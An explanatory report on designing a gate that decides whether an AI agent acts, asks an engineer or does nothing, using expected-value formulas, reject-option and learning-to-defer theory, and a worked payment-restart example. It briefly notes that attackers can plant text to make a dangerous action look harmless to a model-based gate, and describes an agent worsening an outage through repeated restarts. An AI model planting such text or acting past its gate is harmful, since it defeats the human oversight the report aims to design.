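# Deciding when an AI agent should act, ask a person or do nothing by weighing benefit, risk and the cost of oversight

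## What the gate decides and what it weighs

When an AI agent that looks after a computer system finds something it could do, it can act, ask a person first or do nothing. Suppose a payment service starts failing in the middle of the night, and the agent monitoring it proposes a restart. The restart may clear the fault within a minute, or it may make matters worse, for instance by cutting off payments that were halfway through. The agent can also wake an engineer who knows the service. One way to choose is to estimate the benefit of the restart, the damage it could do and the burden of waking the engineer, and weigh them against each other.

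### Agents, pages and approval requests

An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can use software tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the loop: the model receives a goal, reasons over the available information, selects a tool and its settings, observes the result, and repeats until it concludes that it has reached the goal. A proposed action is a tool call that has not run yet, such as "restart the checkout service". The gate is the component that decides whether to run the call, hold it for a person, or drop it.

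Escalating means handing the decision to a person before anything happens, usually through a page or an approval request. A page is an alarm sent to the engineer on call, day or night. The engineers who keep Google's services running typically have five minutes to acknowledge one, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026). An approval request is narrower, since the person approves or rejects one exact action. In Podala Narasimha's design, the request shows who asked for the work, the reason, the exact settings and a preview of the change. The engineer's approval covers only that call and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it.

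*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates requests for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") from requests for a missing fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"). The gate deals with permission. An agent that lacks a fact needs to be told it, because approval doesn't supply it.

Nor does approval make an action right. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas walk through a simulated outage in which the agent recommended a restart, the engineer looked over the plan and authorised it, and the restart failed. The fault lay in a recent configuration change. (Google's *AI in SRE* describes later-stage systems, AI Operator and Actus, for mitigation without a person in the loop.)

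### Doing nothing, and why the gate is a separate decision

Leaving the payment service alone means customers cannot pay while the fault lasts, but the fault may clear, or the next few minutes of logs may show that a restart would have been pointless. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, defines the value of silence to include the chance to observe more and step in later. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for applications built from many small services that call one another. This gate treats "wait for more evidence" and "deliberately do nothing" as separate options, alongside escalation and the repairs themselves.

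The three-way choice is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each e-mail as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment itself. Horvitz argued that a program should act on its own only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of not acting.

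Dai and colleagues criticize existing repair systems for using one score to decide both which action is the best candidate and whether to run it at all. The best candidate can still be worse than doing nothing. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that worsens an incident by repeatedly restarting a service whose failures come from a downstream database. Whether an action is safe also depends on the circumstances. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that returning to an earlier version of a program is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. The gate should therefore treat the same proposed action differently in those two situations.

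In most systems the gate therefore sits in the software around the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe three common arrangements: a person approves every consequential action beforehand, a person reviews results afterwards, or the agent runs freely until a risk signal stops it. They treat the degree of autonomy as a setting that an operator can change for each task, tool or organisation. Only the first and third arrangements involve escalation in the sense used here, because a review afterwards comes too late to prevent the action.

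### Four terms the gate depends on

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A raffle ticket that pays 100 euros one time in fifty and otherwise nothing has an expected value of two euros, although no ticket pays that amount. The expected benefit of the restart is the same kind of average, taken over the nights when it would work and the nights when it would not.

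*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. If an agent gives a 90 percent chance of success to repairs that work only six times in ten, every average computed from its probabilities will be too favourable and the gate will act too often. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which derives rules for sending uncertain cases to people, assumes that probabilities are calibrated and advises practitioners to check this before choosing a threshold.

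*Blast radius* is how much of a system an action can affect if it goes wrong. Switching off the mains for a whole building has a larger blast radius than switching off the fuse for one room. *Reversibility* is how likely someone is to succeed in undoing the action, and how quickly they could do it. *DelegationBench* gives the example of a file, which is easy to recover from the Trash but not after permanent deletion.

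These last two are needed because the probability of success is not enough. Dai and colleagues compare restarting a database with clearing a cache, a store of temporary copies that the system can rebuild. Both might have a 70 percent chance of fixing an incident, so a gate that used only that probability would treat them alike. But on scales from zero to one, they give the database restart a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, and they give clearing the cache 0.10 and 0.98.

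### The objective

In words: choose the option with the highest expected benefit, after subtracting a weighted amount for expected harm and another for the cost of human review. As a formula:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\{\text{act},\ \text{ask},\ \text{do nothing}\}}\bigl[\,B(a)-\lambda H(a)-\mu C(a)\,\bigr]$$

The gate chooses the option $a^{*}$ that makes the bracket largest. $B$ is the expected benefit. $H$ is the expected harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each way the option can go wrong by the size of the damage and adding the results. $C$ is the cost of the reviewer's time and interruption. The risk weight $\lambda$ is the number of units of benefit the organisation demands for accepting one more unit of expected harm, and $\mu$ is the equivalent weight for review cost. If benefit and review cost are both in euros, $\mu=1$ is the natural starting point.

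Benefit means benefit compared with doing nothing, so "do nothing" scores zero. When the payment service is down, the continuing outage enters the formula once, as the loss that a successful restart would avoid. Counting it again as a harm of doing nothing would bias the gate towards acting. Likewise, $H$ includes only the additional damage that the action itself causes.

The entries for asking are less obvious because the engineer may approve or refuse the restart, so $B$ and $H$ are averages over both answers. The outage also continues while the agent waits for an answer. This lowers the benefit of asking and isn't counted in $C$, which covers only the burden of the review on the person.

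Organisations that cannot settle on a value for $\lambda$ can instead set a limit on expected harm, the risk limit $\varepsilon$. The gate then looks for the best option whose expected harm stays under $\varepsilon$. In Dai and colleagues' system, the operator sets an acceptable rate of repairs that fail or make things worse, and the system aims for the highest repair success within that limit.

### A family of formulas

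This objective has no agreed standard version. Related formulations differ in the factors they include and the options they allow.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on agents that write and deliver software, contains the most similar published equation. It takes the expected value of a plan and subtracts weighted terms for computing cost, expected loss from failure, and human attention. The paper calls the weights "organizational policy, not universal constants" and presents the equation as conceptual. (Unlike in this report, $\lambda$ there multiplies the computing cost and $\mu$ the loss from failure.) Tang and colleagues add the user's long-term benefit and subtract separate amounts for interruption, questioning, mistaken execution and loss of privacy. They then compare the best permitted intervention with silence.

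Methods differ even in how they break ties. Tang and colleagues break them in favour of silence, whereas *CATWAY* (2026), which has a robot execute, query or refuse a command according to expected cost, breaks them in favour of asking.

Other members of the family set a policy for a whole stream of actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models what share of an agent's actions should run without review. If the expected harm of an unreviewed action is constant, it is best to review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Reviewing only some actions becomes best once errors can spread from one unreviewed action to the next. With the book's illustrative numbers, roughly a fifth of actions should be reviewed when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and almost all when it is 0.8 of that cost. The book calls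 this a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns a higher cost to an escalated decision than to an autonomous one and adds a penalty $\lambda$ for autonomous errors. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) looks for the level of automation with the lowest total cost at a given tolerance for risk. Such models help with staffing and general policy, but they are less useful for deciding on a single restart at night because they don't include the benefit of that particular restart.

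### Fixed approval tiers

Many deployed gates don't weigh benefit, risk and the cost of oversight against each other. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), agent frameworks usually check whether each proposed action looks risky and pause the risky ones for a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a rule, under which the agent escalates if any of three conditions holds. These are that the probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than the agent's spending limit.

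AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers of oversight to its customers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. A companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter and gives a baseline by type of operation. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need tighter controls.

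Podala Narasimha's table for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, also takes into account where the action happens, such as in staging (the test copy of a system) or production (the copy customers use).

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | runs alone | runs alone | runs alone |
| Propose (draft a change, do a dry run) | runs alone | runs alone | runs alone; a person reviews and merges the draft |
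| Act (change the system) | runs alone | runs with notice | needs approval |
| Destructive (delete) | needs approval | needs approval | forbidden |

A table like this needs no probabilities, anyone can audit it, and it is hard to manipulate. AWS warns against letting a language model make the final classification if the model has read the same untrusted material as the request, since an attacker could plant text there that makes a dangerous action look harmless. A gate that takes its estimates of $B$ and $H$ from such a model has the same weakness.

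The tiers use impact and reversibility to approximate expected harm, but they leave out the rest of the formula. They don't account for the benefit of an action. The payment restart falls under "act" in production, so it needs approval whether every customer is locked out or a handful see an occasional error. They also don't account for the burden on the engineer, since the restart needs approval whether she is at her desk at noon or has already been paged five times that night. AWS warns that sending everything to reviewers produces rubber-stamping. It recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue and suggests adjusting the tiers from time to time if reviewers show signs of fatigue. But the length of the queue doesn't change the tier of an action waiting in it.

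Sorting actions into tiers also takes judgement, and people disagree. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*. Their agreement on whether the agent should act without asking was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a similar figure, 0.52 on a related scale, for 125 actions that reviewers labelled by hand. A tier table settles such disagreements in advance, so the gate is consistent, but its decisions may still be wrong.

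*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions, and asks for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Either kind of gate could meet that description, and an organisation can use both. Tang and colleagues apply permissions first, as a hard boundary that no expected benefit can override, and weigh only the options that remain. *Beyond Code Generation* likewise makes its formula subject to mandatory security rules. In the payment example, a fixed rule would still forbid the agent to delete the production database, however large the estimated gain, and the gate would weigh actions like the restart.

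## How expected values decide between acting, asking and doing nothing

The objective is easiest to follow through a numerical example. The one below is invented and uses round figures, but it has the same structure as the payment restart. Schlaifer (1959) taught choosing by expected value in a textbook on business decisions, and thought that sensible businessmen already did this by intuition when a problem was simple enough.

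### The restart in numbers

The fault costs 200 dollars a minute and clears by itself after 30 minutes, so doing nothing loses 6,000 dollars. A restart fixes it at once nine times in ten. Otherwise, the restart does 20,000 dollars of damage, perhaps by corrupting half-finished payments, and the fault still lasts the full 30 minutes. Paging the engineer costs 300 dollars in her time and lost sleep, and she takes ten minutes to answer. She approves every restart that would work and stops 80 percent of those that would do damage, so the catch rate $q$ is 0.8.

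Doing nothing scores zero, as before.

Acting saves 6,000 dollars with probability 0.9, an expected benefit of 5,400. It does 20,000 dollars of damage with probability 0.1, an expected harm of 2,000.

If the agent asks first, the fault has only 20 minutes left to run when the engineer answers, so a successful restart saves 4,000 dollars instead of 6,000. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 4,000, or 3,600 dollars. She fails to stop one in five damaging restarts, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 20,000, or 400 dollars. Paging her costs another 300 dollars.

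| Option | Expected benefit (dollars) | Expected harm (dollars) | Review cost (dollars) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 5,400 | 2,000 | 0 | 5,400 − 2,000λ |
| Ask | 3,600 | 400 | 300 | 3,300 − 400λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

What remains is the risk weight $\lambda$, which the organisation chooses. Acting and asking are equally good where their scores are equal, and asking is as good as doing nothing where its score is zero:

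$$5400-2000\lambda=3300-400\lambda\;\Rightarrow\;\lambda\approx1.31,\qquad 3300-400\lambda=0\;\Rightarrow\;\lambda=8.25$$

The gate should therefore restart the service without asking if $\lambda$ is below 1.31, page the engineer if it is between 1.31 and 8.25, and leave the fault alone if it is higher. An organisation that counts a dollar of expected harm as a dollar ($\lambda=1$) gets 3,400 from acting and 2,900 from asking, so it restarts the service without paging the engineer. At $\lambda=2$ acting is worth 1,400 and asking 2,500, so it pages the engineer. At $\lambda=10$ the 400 dollars of expected harm that the engineer would fail to catch count as 4,000, which is more than the benefit of asking, so it leaves the fault alone.

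If there were no engineer to ask, the agent would restart the service when $\lambda$ was below 2.7 and do nothing when it was above. For organisations with $\lambda$ between 1.31 and 2.7, the option to ask adds a review to restarts that would otherwise have gone ahead without one, which makes these organisations more careful. Between 2.7 and 8.25, the agent asks instead of doing nothing. This makes organisations in that range bolder, because the service gets restarts that it would not otherwise have had.

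The comparison between acting and asking can also be written without the example's numbers. Asking is better than acting when

$$\lambda\,q\,H_{\text{act}}>C+D$$

where $H_{\text{act}}$ is the expected harm of acting without review, $C$ is the cost of the page and $D$ is the expected benefit lost while waiting for the answer. The left side is the weighted harm that the reviewer can expect to prevent. In the example it is 1,600λ. The right side is 300 + 1,800, because each of the ten minutes of waiting costs 200 dollars in the nine cases out of ten where the restart would have worked. The delay is six times as expensive as the page.

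### What moves the borders

Suppose the page costs 1,500 dollars instead of 300, because the engineer has already been up twice that night and will get little done the next day. Asking is now worth 2,100 − 400λ. The borders move to 2.06 and 5.25, so the range in which asking is best shrinks at both ends. A more expensive page therefore leads to more unreviewed action and more inaction. An operations manager who sees more unreviewed restarts after a cut in the on-call team should also expect more neglected faults, though in services with a different risk weight from those being restarted.

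Review is worth most at a risk weight of $\lambda=2.7$, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. Asking scores 2,520 there before subtracting the cost of the page, so if the page costs more than 2,520 dollars, asking is not the best option at any risk weight.

Slow answers have the same effect. If a page costs 300 dollars, asking is never the best choice once the answer takes longer than about 22 minutes. Shorter delays can also change the decision. At $\lambda=1$, the gate should act alone if the answer takes ten minutes, but ask if the engineer can answer within seven.

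A more expensive fault strengthens the case for acting without asking. If the fault costs 1,000 dollars a minute because every customer is locked out, the border between acting and asking rises from 1.31 to 5.81. An organisation with a risk weight of 5 would page the engineer about the smaller fault but restart at once for the larger one, even though the restart has the same probability of success and the same possible damage in both cases. A fault that clears by itself after ten minutes weakens the case for acting. The engineer's answer would arrive just as the fault ended, so paging would not help, and the gate should act if $\lambda$ is below 0.9 and otherwise leave the fault alone.

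The example also limits the engineer to approving or refusing, but in practice she may know a better repair. If she could fix the fault herself whenever she refused a restart, asking would be worth another 320 dollars (0.08 × 4,000), and its range would widen to between 1.11 and 9.05. The change is modest here because refusals are rare, but it would be much larger for an agent whose proposals are often wrong.

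### The rule with two options

Many treatments drop the third option and keep only acting and asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for this case before testing language models against it. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is right, $c$ the cost of a review and $w$ the larger cost of a wrong action. A correct action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$, while asking costs $c$ whatever the answer. The agent should ask when $c<(1-p)w$, which rearranges to

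$$p<1-\frac{c}{w}$$

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. If a mistake costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 99 percent. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an organisation does not need to put either one in dollars. It does need to decide how many unnecessary reviews it would accept to avoid one mistake.

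DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that, in their model, the expected cost rises with the size of any bias in the agent's stated probabilities, in either direction. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a threshold of 75 percent works like one of 65 percent. With a 300-dollar review and a 1,200-dollar error, the agent would then sometimes act at an expected cost of up to 420 dollars when a review would have been cheaper. Understating the probability wastes money on unnecessary reviews.

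The rule is simple because it assumes a good deal. The reviewer never makes a mistake, nothing is lost while she decides, and there is no option of leaving the matter alone. Applied to the restart, with a 300-dollar page and 20,000 dollars of damage, it puts the threshold at 98.5 percent, so the gate would wake the engineer for a restart that is 90 percent likely to work. But at $\lambda=1$ the full calculation says to go ahead without her. The delay costs 2,000 dollars whenever the restart would have worked, and she catches only 80 percent of the damaging ones, so asking is better than acting only when

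$$(1-p)\times0.8\times20{,}000>300+2{,}000\,p$$

This holds when $p$ is below about 0.87. When $p$ is between 0.87 and 0.985, the two-option rule would page an engineer unnecessarily, mostly because it ignores the cost of the outage during the ten minutes. The two-option rule suits a loan application or a comment awaiting moderation, where an hour's wait may do little harm, but it is a poor fit for a live outage.

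### Chow's reject option

The threshold comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine does not name the character. Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, describes the simplest case, in which a correct reading has no penalty, a rejection has some penalty and a misreading has a larger one. If the penalty for a rejection were as large as the penalty for a misreading, rejecting a character would never be better than guessing.

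Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which later writers usually cite for the rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives it in modern notation. The machine computes the probability of each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest is at most $1-c$, where a rejection costs $c$ and an error costs 1. This is the previous section's threshold with $w=1$. In the 2023 version, the cost of a rejection can differ from case to case, as the cost of paging someone does between noon and three in the morning.

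Chow's 1970 paper also shows that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If the probabilities are accurate, cases at a threshold of 90 percent are wrong one time in ten. When an operator lowers the threshold slightly and the machine accepts a hundred more cases, about ten of them will be errors. The operator can therefore estimate how many more errors a lower threshold would cause by counting how many fewer cases would go to people, without checking any answers. The estimate will be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate.

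Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the rule for mistakes of unequal cost. The machine picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects the case if even that loss exceeds the cost of rejection. For an agent, this rule can put the database restart and the cache clearing from the previous section on different sides of the threshold, although both are equally likely to work. (They also prove that a limit on the average loss among accepted cases leads to the same kind of threshold.)

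A character reader can't choose to do nothing, because somebody has to read the character eventually. But an agent that looks after a live service can often leave a fault alone, so the rule needs a second threshold to cover that option.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz first compared acting with doing nothing, then added the option of asking the user. For LookOut, his e-mail program, the first comparison has four outcomes, since the user either wants the scheduling service or doesn't, and the program either provides it or doesn't. Each outcome has a value between zero and one. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at one probability, which Horvitz calls $p^*$. The program should act if the probability is above $p^*$ and do nothing if it is below.

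In the restart example, a successful restart gains $G$ = 6,000 dollars and a bad one does $L$ = 20,000 dollars of damage. The lines cross where $pG=(1-p)\lambda L$, which gives

$$p^{*}=\frac{\lambda L}{\lambda L+G}$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is about 0.77. The threshold is high because the possible damage is more than three times the possible gain.

Asking adds a third line, which is usually flatter than the line for acting. An unnecessary question does less harm than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the service, asking is worse than providing it. If the line for asking lies above the other two in the middle of the range, there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. For the restart at $\lambda=1$, they are about 0.54 and 0.87. The gate therefore leaves the fault alone if the restart has a 50 percent chance of success, pages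 the engineer at 70 percent, and acts at the example's 90 percent. At $\lambda=2$, the thresholds rise to 0.69 and 0.93, so the same 90 percent restart goes to the engineer.

The line for asking can also be so low that it is never the highest. The agent then never asks, and the gate has a single threshold at $p^*$. This happened above when the page became too expensive.

Horvitz lets the thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting rises. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. The value of an offer also depends on its timing. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar, and used this result to delay LookOut's offers until the user was likely to be ready. An agent could similarly delay paging an engineer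 if a fault can wait until morning.

LookOut's users could enter values for the outcomes and let the program compute the two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies some set of values. In the restart example, an operator who lets the agent restart the service alone only when it is at least 95 percent sure, and wants a page just below that, is behaving as if the risk weight $\lambda$ were 2.75. She can check whether she agrees with that weight, even if she has never thought about one before.

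### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, as if whoever handles it afterwards were always equally good. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed learning to defer, a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing. Their model either answers or passes the case to a decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks but may also be biased or inconsistent. The penalty for passing a case is the decision-maker's own loss on that case, rather than the fixed amount used in ordinary rejection. They prove that learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary rejection when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, so Chow's setting is a special case of theirs.

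Their example is a model that screens for melanoma. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

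Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best possible rule for the case where all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They note that a charge for the expert's time is easy to add. If $m$ is the probability that the expert is right, the rule becomes

$$p<m-\frac{c}{w}$$

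With a perfect expert ($m=1$), this reduces to the two-option threshold. Suppose a mistake costs four times as much as a review. If the engineer is right 95 percent of the time about network faults, the agent should hand them over when it is less than 70 percent sure. If she is right only 70 percent of the time about a database she has never worked on, the threshold falls to 45 percent. A single threshold for both would send her too many database faults and too few network faults. Her accuracy can also change over a single night, since tired reviewers catch fewer mistakes.

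In learning to defer, the expert takes over the case and gives her own answer, so the benefit of deferring depends on how often she is right. An engineer who can only approve or refuse a restart cannot propose something better. The benefit of asking her depends on how many bad restarts she stops and how many good ones she lets through. The restart example therefore uses a catch rate where Mozannar and Sontag use the expert's accuracy.

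They also show why training the model first and adding the gate afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and a simple model cannot learn both. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may end up good at neither. If it is trained together with the gate, it can specialise in the smaller group, and the gate can send the rest to the expert. The same reasoning would favour making a repair agent good at the faults that engineers handle badly or slowly, even if it became worse at the ones they fix easily.

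The experiments in these papers are further from real operations than the theory is. Madras and colleagues could not easily get records of real decisions, so they simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Deferring to them made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the decision-makers were flawed. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive messages and chest X-rays, and simulated the experts in much of the work. Neither paper includes a fault that does more damage the longer the expert takes to decide.

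### Gathering evidence before deciding

The agent can gather more evidence before choosing among the three options. It can read more logs, restart one of the service's fifty copies, or run the restart on a test system. Gathering evidence takes time, and the gate needs an estimate of the evidence's value to compare this step with the other options.

*The Value of Information in War* traces the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who published it in 1966, and explains it with an umbrella. If there is a 10 percent chance of heavy rain that would ruin a 500-dollar suit, going out without an umbrella has an expected loss of 50 dollars. A 20-dollar umbrella is therefore worth buying, and the day costs 20 dollars whatever the weather. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy the umbrella only on the one day in ten when it rains, at an average cost of 2 dollars. The forecast saves 18 dollars on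 average, which is the most anyone should pay for it. Howard's own example, retold in *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, is a construction company deciding how much to pay to learn the lowest rival bid before it submits its own. In both cases, the value of the information is the best expected result when the choice comes after the information, minus the best expected result without it.

Suppose the agent has a perfect test that takes two minutes and shows whether the restart would work. If it would, the agent restarts the service with 28 minutes of the fault left and saves 5,600 dollars. If it wouldn't, the agent leaves the fault alone. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 5,600, or 5,040 dollars, and the expected harm is zero. At $\lambda=1$, the best option without the test is to act at once, which is worth 3,400 dollars, so the test adds 1,640 dollars even after the delay. An instant result would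 add 2,000 dollars, the whole expected harm of acting without the test, so the two-minute delay costs 360 dollars.

A test is worth running only if the better decision gains more than the delay costs. Each minute of delay costs 180 dollars in expected benefit, so at $\lambda=1$ even a perfect test is worth running only if it takes less than about 11 minutes. A more cautious organisation should be willing to wait longer. At $\lambda=2$ the alternative to the test is paging a person, which is worth 2,500, and a perfect test is worth up to 16 minutes. An organisation that gives damage very little weight, with $\lambda$ below 0.18, should restart without running even the two-minute test.

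Real tests are rarely perfect, and a test is worthless if no result would change what the agent does. At $\lambda=1$ the agent restarts the service without asking whenever the chance of success is above 0.87. If checking the logs can only move its estimate from 0.90 to 0.88 or 0.92, the agent will restart the service either way, and the check only prolongs the outage by a few minutes.

A more informative check might raise the estimate to 0.95 two times in three and lower it to 0.80 the third time. This result can change the decision, because at 0.80 the agent should page the engineer. If the check takes two minutes, checking first is worth about 3,470 dollars, slightly more than the 3,400 from acting at once. If it takes three minutes, checking first is worth only about 3,290 dollars, so the agent should skip the check. An agent that can run several checks in a row must repeat the calculation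 after each one, using the new estimate and accounting for how much less of the fault it can still prevent.

Paging the engineer is also a test. It costs 300 dollars, takes ten minutes, catches 80 percent of the bad restarts and never raises a false alarm. The two-minute test is better on every count, so an agent that has one should run it before paging anyone. A check that is too weak to decide the question by itself can still help the person who decides. For example, if spending two minutes on a summary of recent changes raised the engineer's catch rate from 80 to 100 percent, asking with the summary would be worth 2,940 dollars at $\lambda=2$, against 2,500 without it.

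Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, build this into learning to defer. Their system chooses which person or model should handle a case and what extra information to provide, before seeing that information. A source is worth using for a given expert exactly when it is expected to reduce that expert's losses by more than its fee. The same source can correct one expert's mistakes but barely help another, so the best expert with extra information may not be the best without it. The gate should therefore compare experts using whichever option gives each the lowest expected losses plus fees, including the option of no extra information.

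This comparison is easy to get wrong in training. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with two experts. The first has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, because the advice itself has a high cost. The second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. One natural training method multiplies a score for the choice of expert by a score for the choice of advice. A system trained this way picks the second expert, because the cost of the advice counts against the first even though the best choice doesn't use it. In the restart example, the equivalent mistake would be to rule out paging the engineer because a full diagnostic report for her takes half an hour, when she could have answered without it in ten minutes.

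## Estimating what an action would gain and what it could break

The restart example assumed a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of causing 20,000 dollars of damage. In practice someone has to estimate these figures, usually from past incidents, and small errors in them can change the decision.

### The gain over leaving the fault alone

To estimate the benefit of a restart, an operator needs to know how long the fault lasts with it and how long it would have lasted without it, but one incident shows only one of the two. The fault in the example clears by itself after 30 minutes. If the operator counts a restart as a success whenever the fault is gone an hour later, even restarts that did nothing will look successful. The operator can better estimate how long a fault lasts on its own from faults of the same kind that nobody touched, perhaps because the engineer was slow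 to answer.

Delay usually reduces the benefit, but the average duration of past faults can be a poor guide to how much a restart would still save. Suppose half of the faults last 10 minutes and the other half 50, so that the average is still 30. After ten minutes the short faults are over, and any fault still running will last another 40. A successful restart then saves 8,000 dollars, twice the estimate based on the average. The gate should therefore revise its estimate of the remaining time as the fault continues.

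A repair's success rate in past incidents is also misleading if engineers used the repair mostly on easy cases. Suppose a service has had 200 faults, 100 from stuck processes and 100 from its database. A restart always clears a stuck process, but it fixes only 60 percent of the database faults and does damage in the rest. The engineers could often tell which was which, so they restarted the service for 75 of the stuck processes and 25 of the database faults, and handled the others differently. Of their 100 restarts, 90 worked. But an agent that restarted the service for every fault would fix only 160 of the 200, or 80 percent.

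The true chance of damage is then 0.2 instead of 0.1, and acting is worth 4,800 − 4,000λ dollars. At $\lambda=1$ its value falls from 3,400 dollars to 800. The value of asking falls much less, from 2,900 to 2,100, because the engineer stops most of the damaging restarts. The gate should therefore page her, but if it uses the 90 percent figure it will restart the service, which is worth 1,300 dollars less per fault on average.

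If the log records the cause of each fault, the operator can calculate a separate success rate for each kind. At $\lambda=1$, the agent should restart stuck processes without asking. It should page the engineer about a database fault, because acting is worth minus 4,400 dollars and asking is worth 500 dollars. Calculating separate rates won't correct the estimate if the engineers relied on something they never wrote down, such as the shape of a graph. For repairs that are cheap and easy to undo, the operator can instead randomly choose whether the agent acts or waits, and compare the results.

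Much smaller errors can also change the decision. At $\lambda=1$, asking becomes better than acting once the chance of damage reaches about 13 percent. An estimate of 10 percent from 100 restarts has a standard error of three percentage points, so sampling error alone can make the gate's decision wrong. The estimated cost of the outage would have to be off by more than a quarter to change the same decision, since the threshold is about 144 dollars a minute, and the operator can check that estimate against sales records.

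### Probability, severity and exposure

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which describes a risk by listing what can go wrong, how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Wall adds how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. The risk weight $\lambda$ represents this aversion in the gate's formula, so the estimate of harm should not include it.

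The damage depends on exposure, meaning how many people, payments or machines the failure would reach. If a bad restart corrupts 400 half-finished payments and each costs 50 dollars to fix, the damage is 20,000 dollars, as in the example. At noon there might be 4,000 such payments, and the same restart with the same chance of failure could do 200,000 dollars of damage. An outage at noon also costs more, which makes ending it more valuable, so the gate should use the same traffic figure to estimate benefit and harm.

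Blast radius adds to the exposure. If other services depend on the one that the agent restarts, their customers count as well. Reversibility reduces the damage that remains. With both included, expected harm is

$$H=\sum_i p_i\,\bigl[\,r_i\,u_i+(1-r_i)\,L_i\,\bigr]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of failure $i$, $L_i$ is the full damage across everything it reaches, $r_i$ is the probability that someone manages to undo it, and $u_i$ is the damage that remains even then. Suppose the engineers can restore the corrupted payments from a backup 70 percent of the time, with 2,000 dollars of damage left over. The average damage from a bad restart falls from 20,000 dollars to 7,400, and the expected harm falls from 2,000 to 740. A slower recovery would raise $u_i$, because the damage continues until it is complete.

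*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to danger, divides risk into six mechanisms, all of which belong in the gate's calculation.

| Mechanism | Example of lower and higher risk | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | a scheduling error; leaked credentials | damage per person or item |
| Scale | one recipient; all employees | exposure |
| Target susceptibility | operational logs; protected health records | damage per person or item |
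| System dependency | a personal draft; a company-wide e-mail template | exposure, through blast radius |
| Reversibility | a file in the trash; confidential information made public | $r_i$ and $u_i$ |
| Oversight | a mandatory confirmation; automatic execution | catch rate $q$, when the agent asks |

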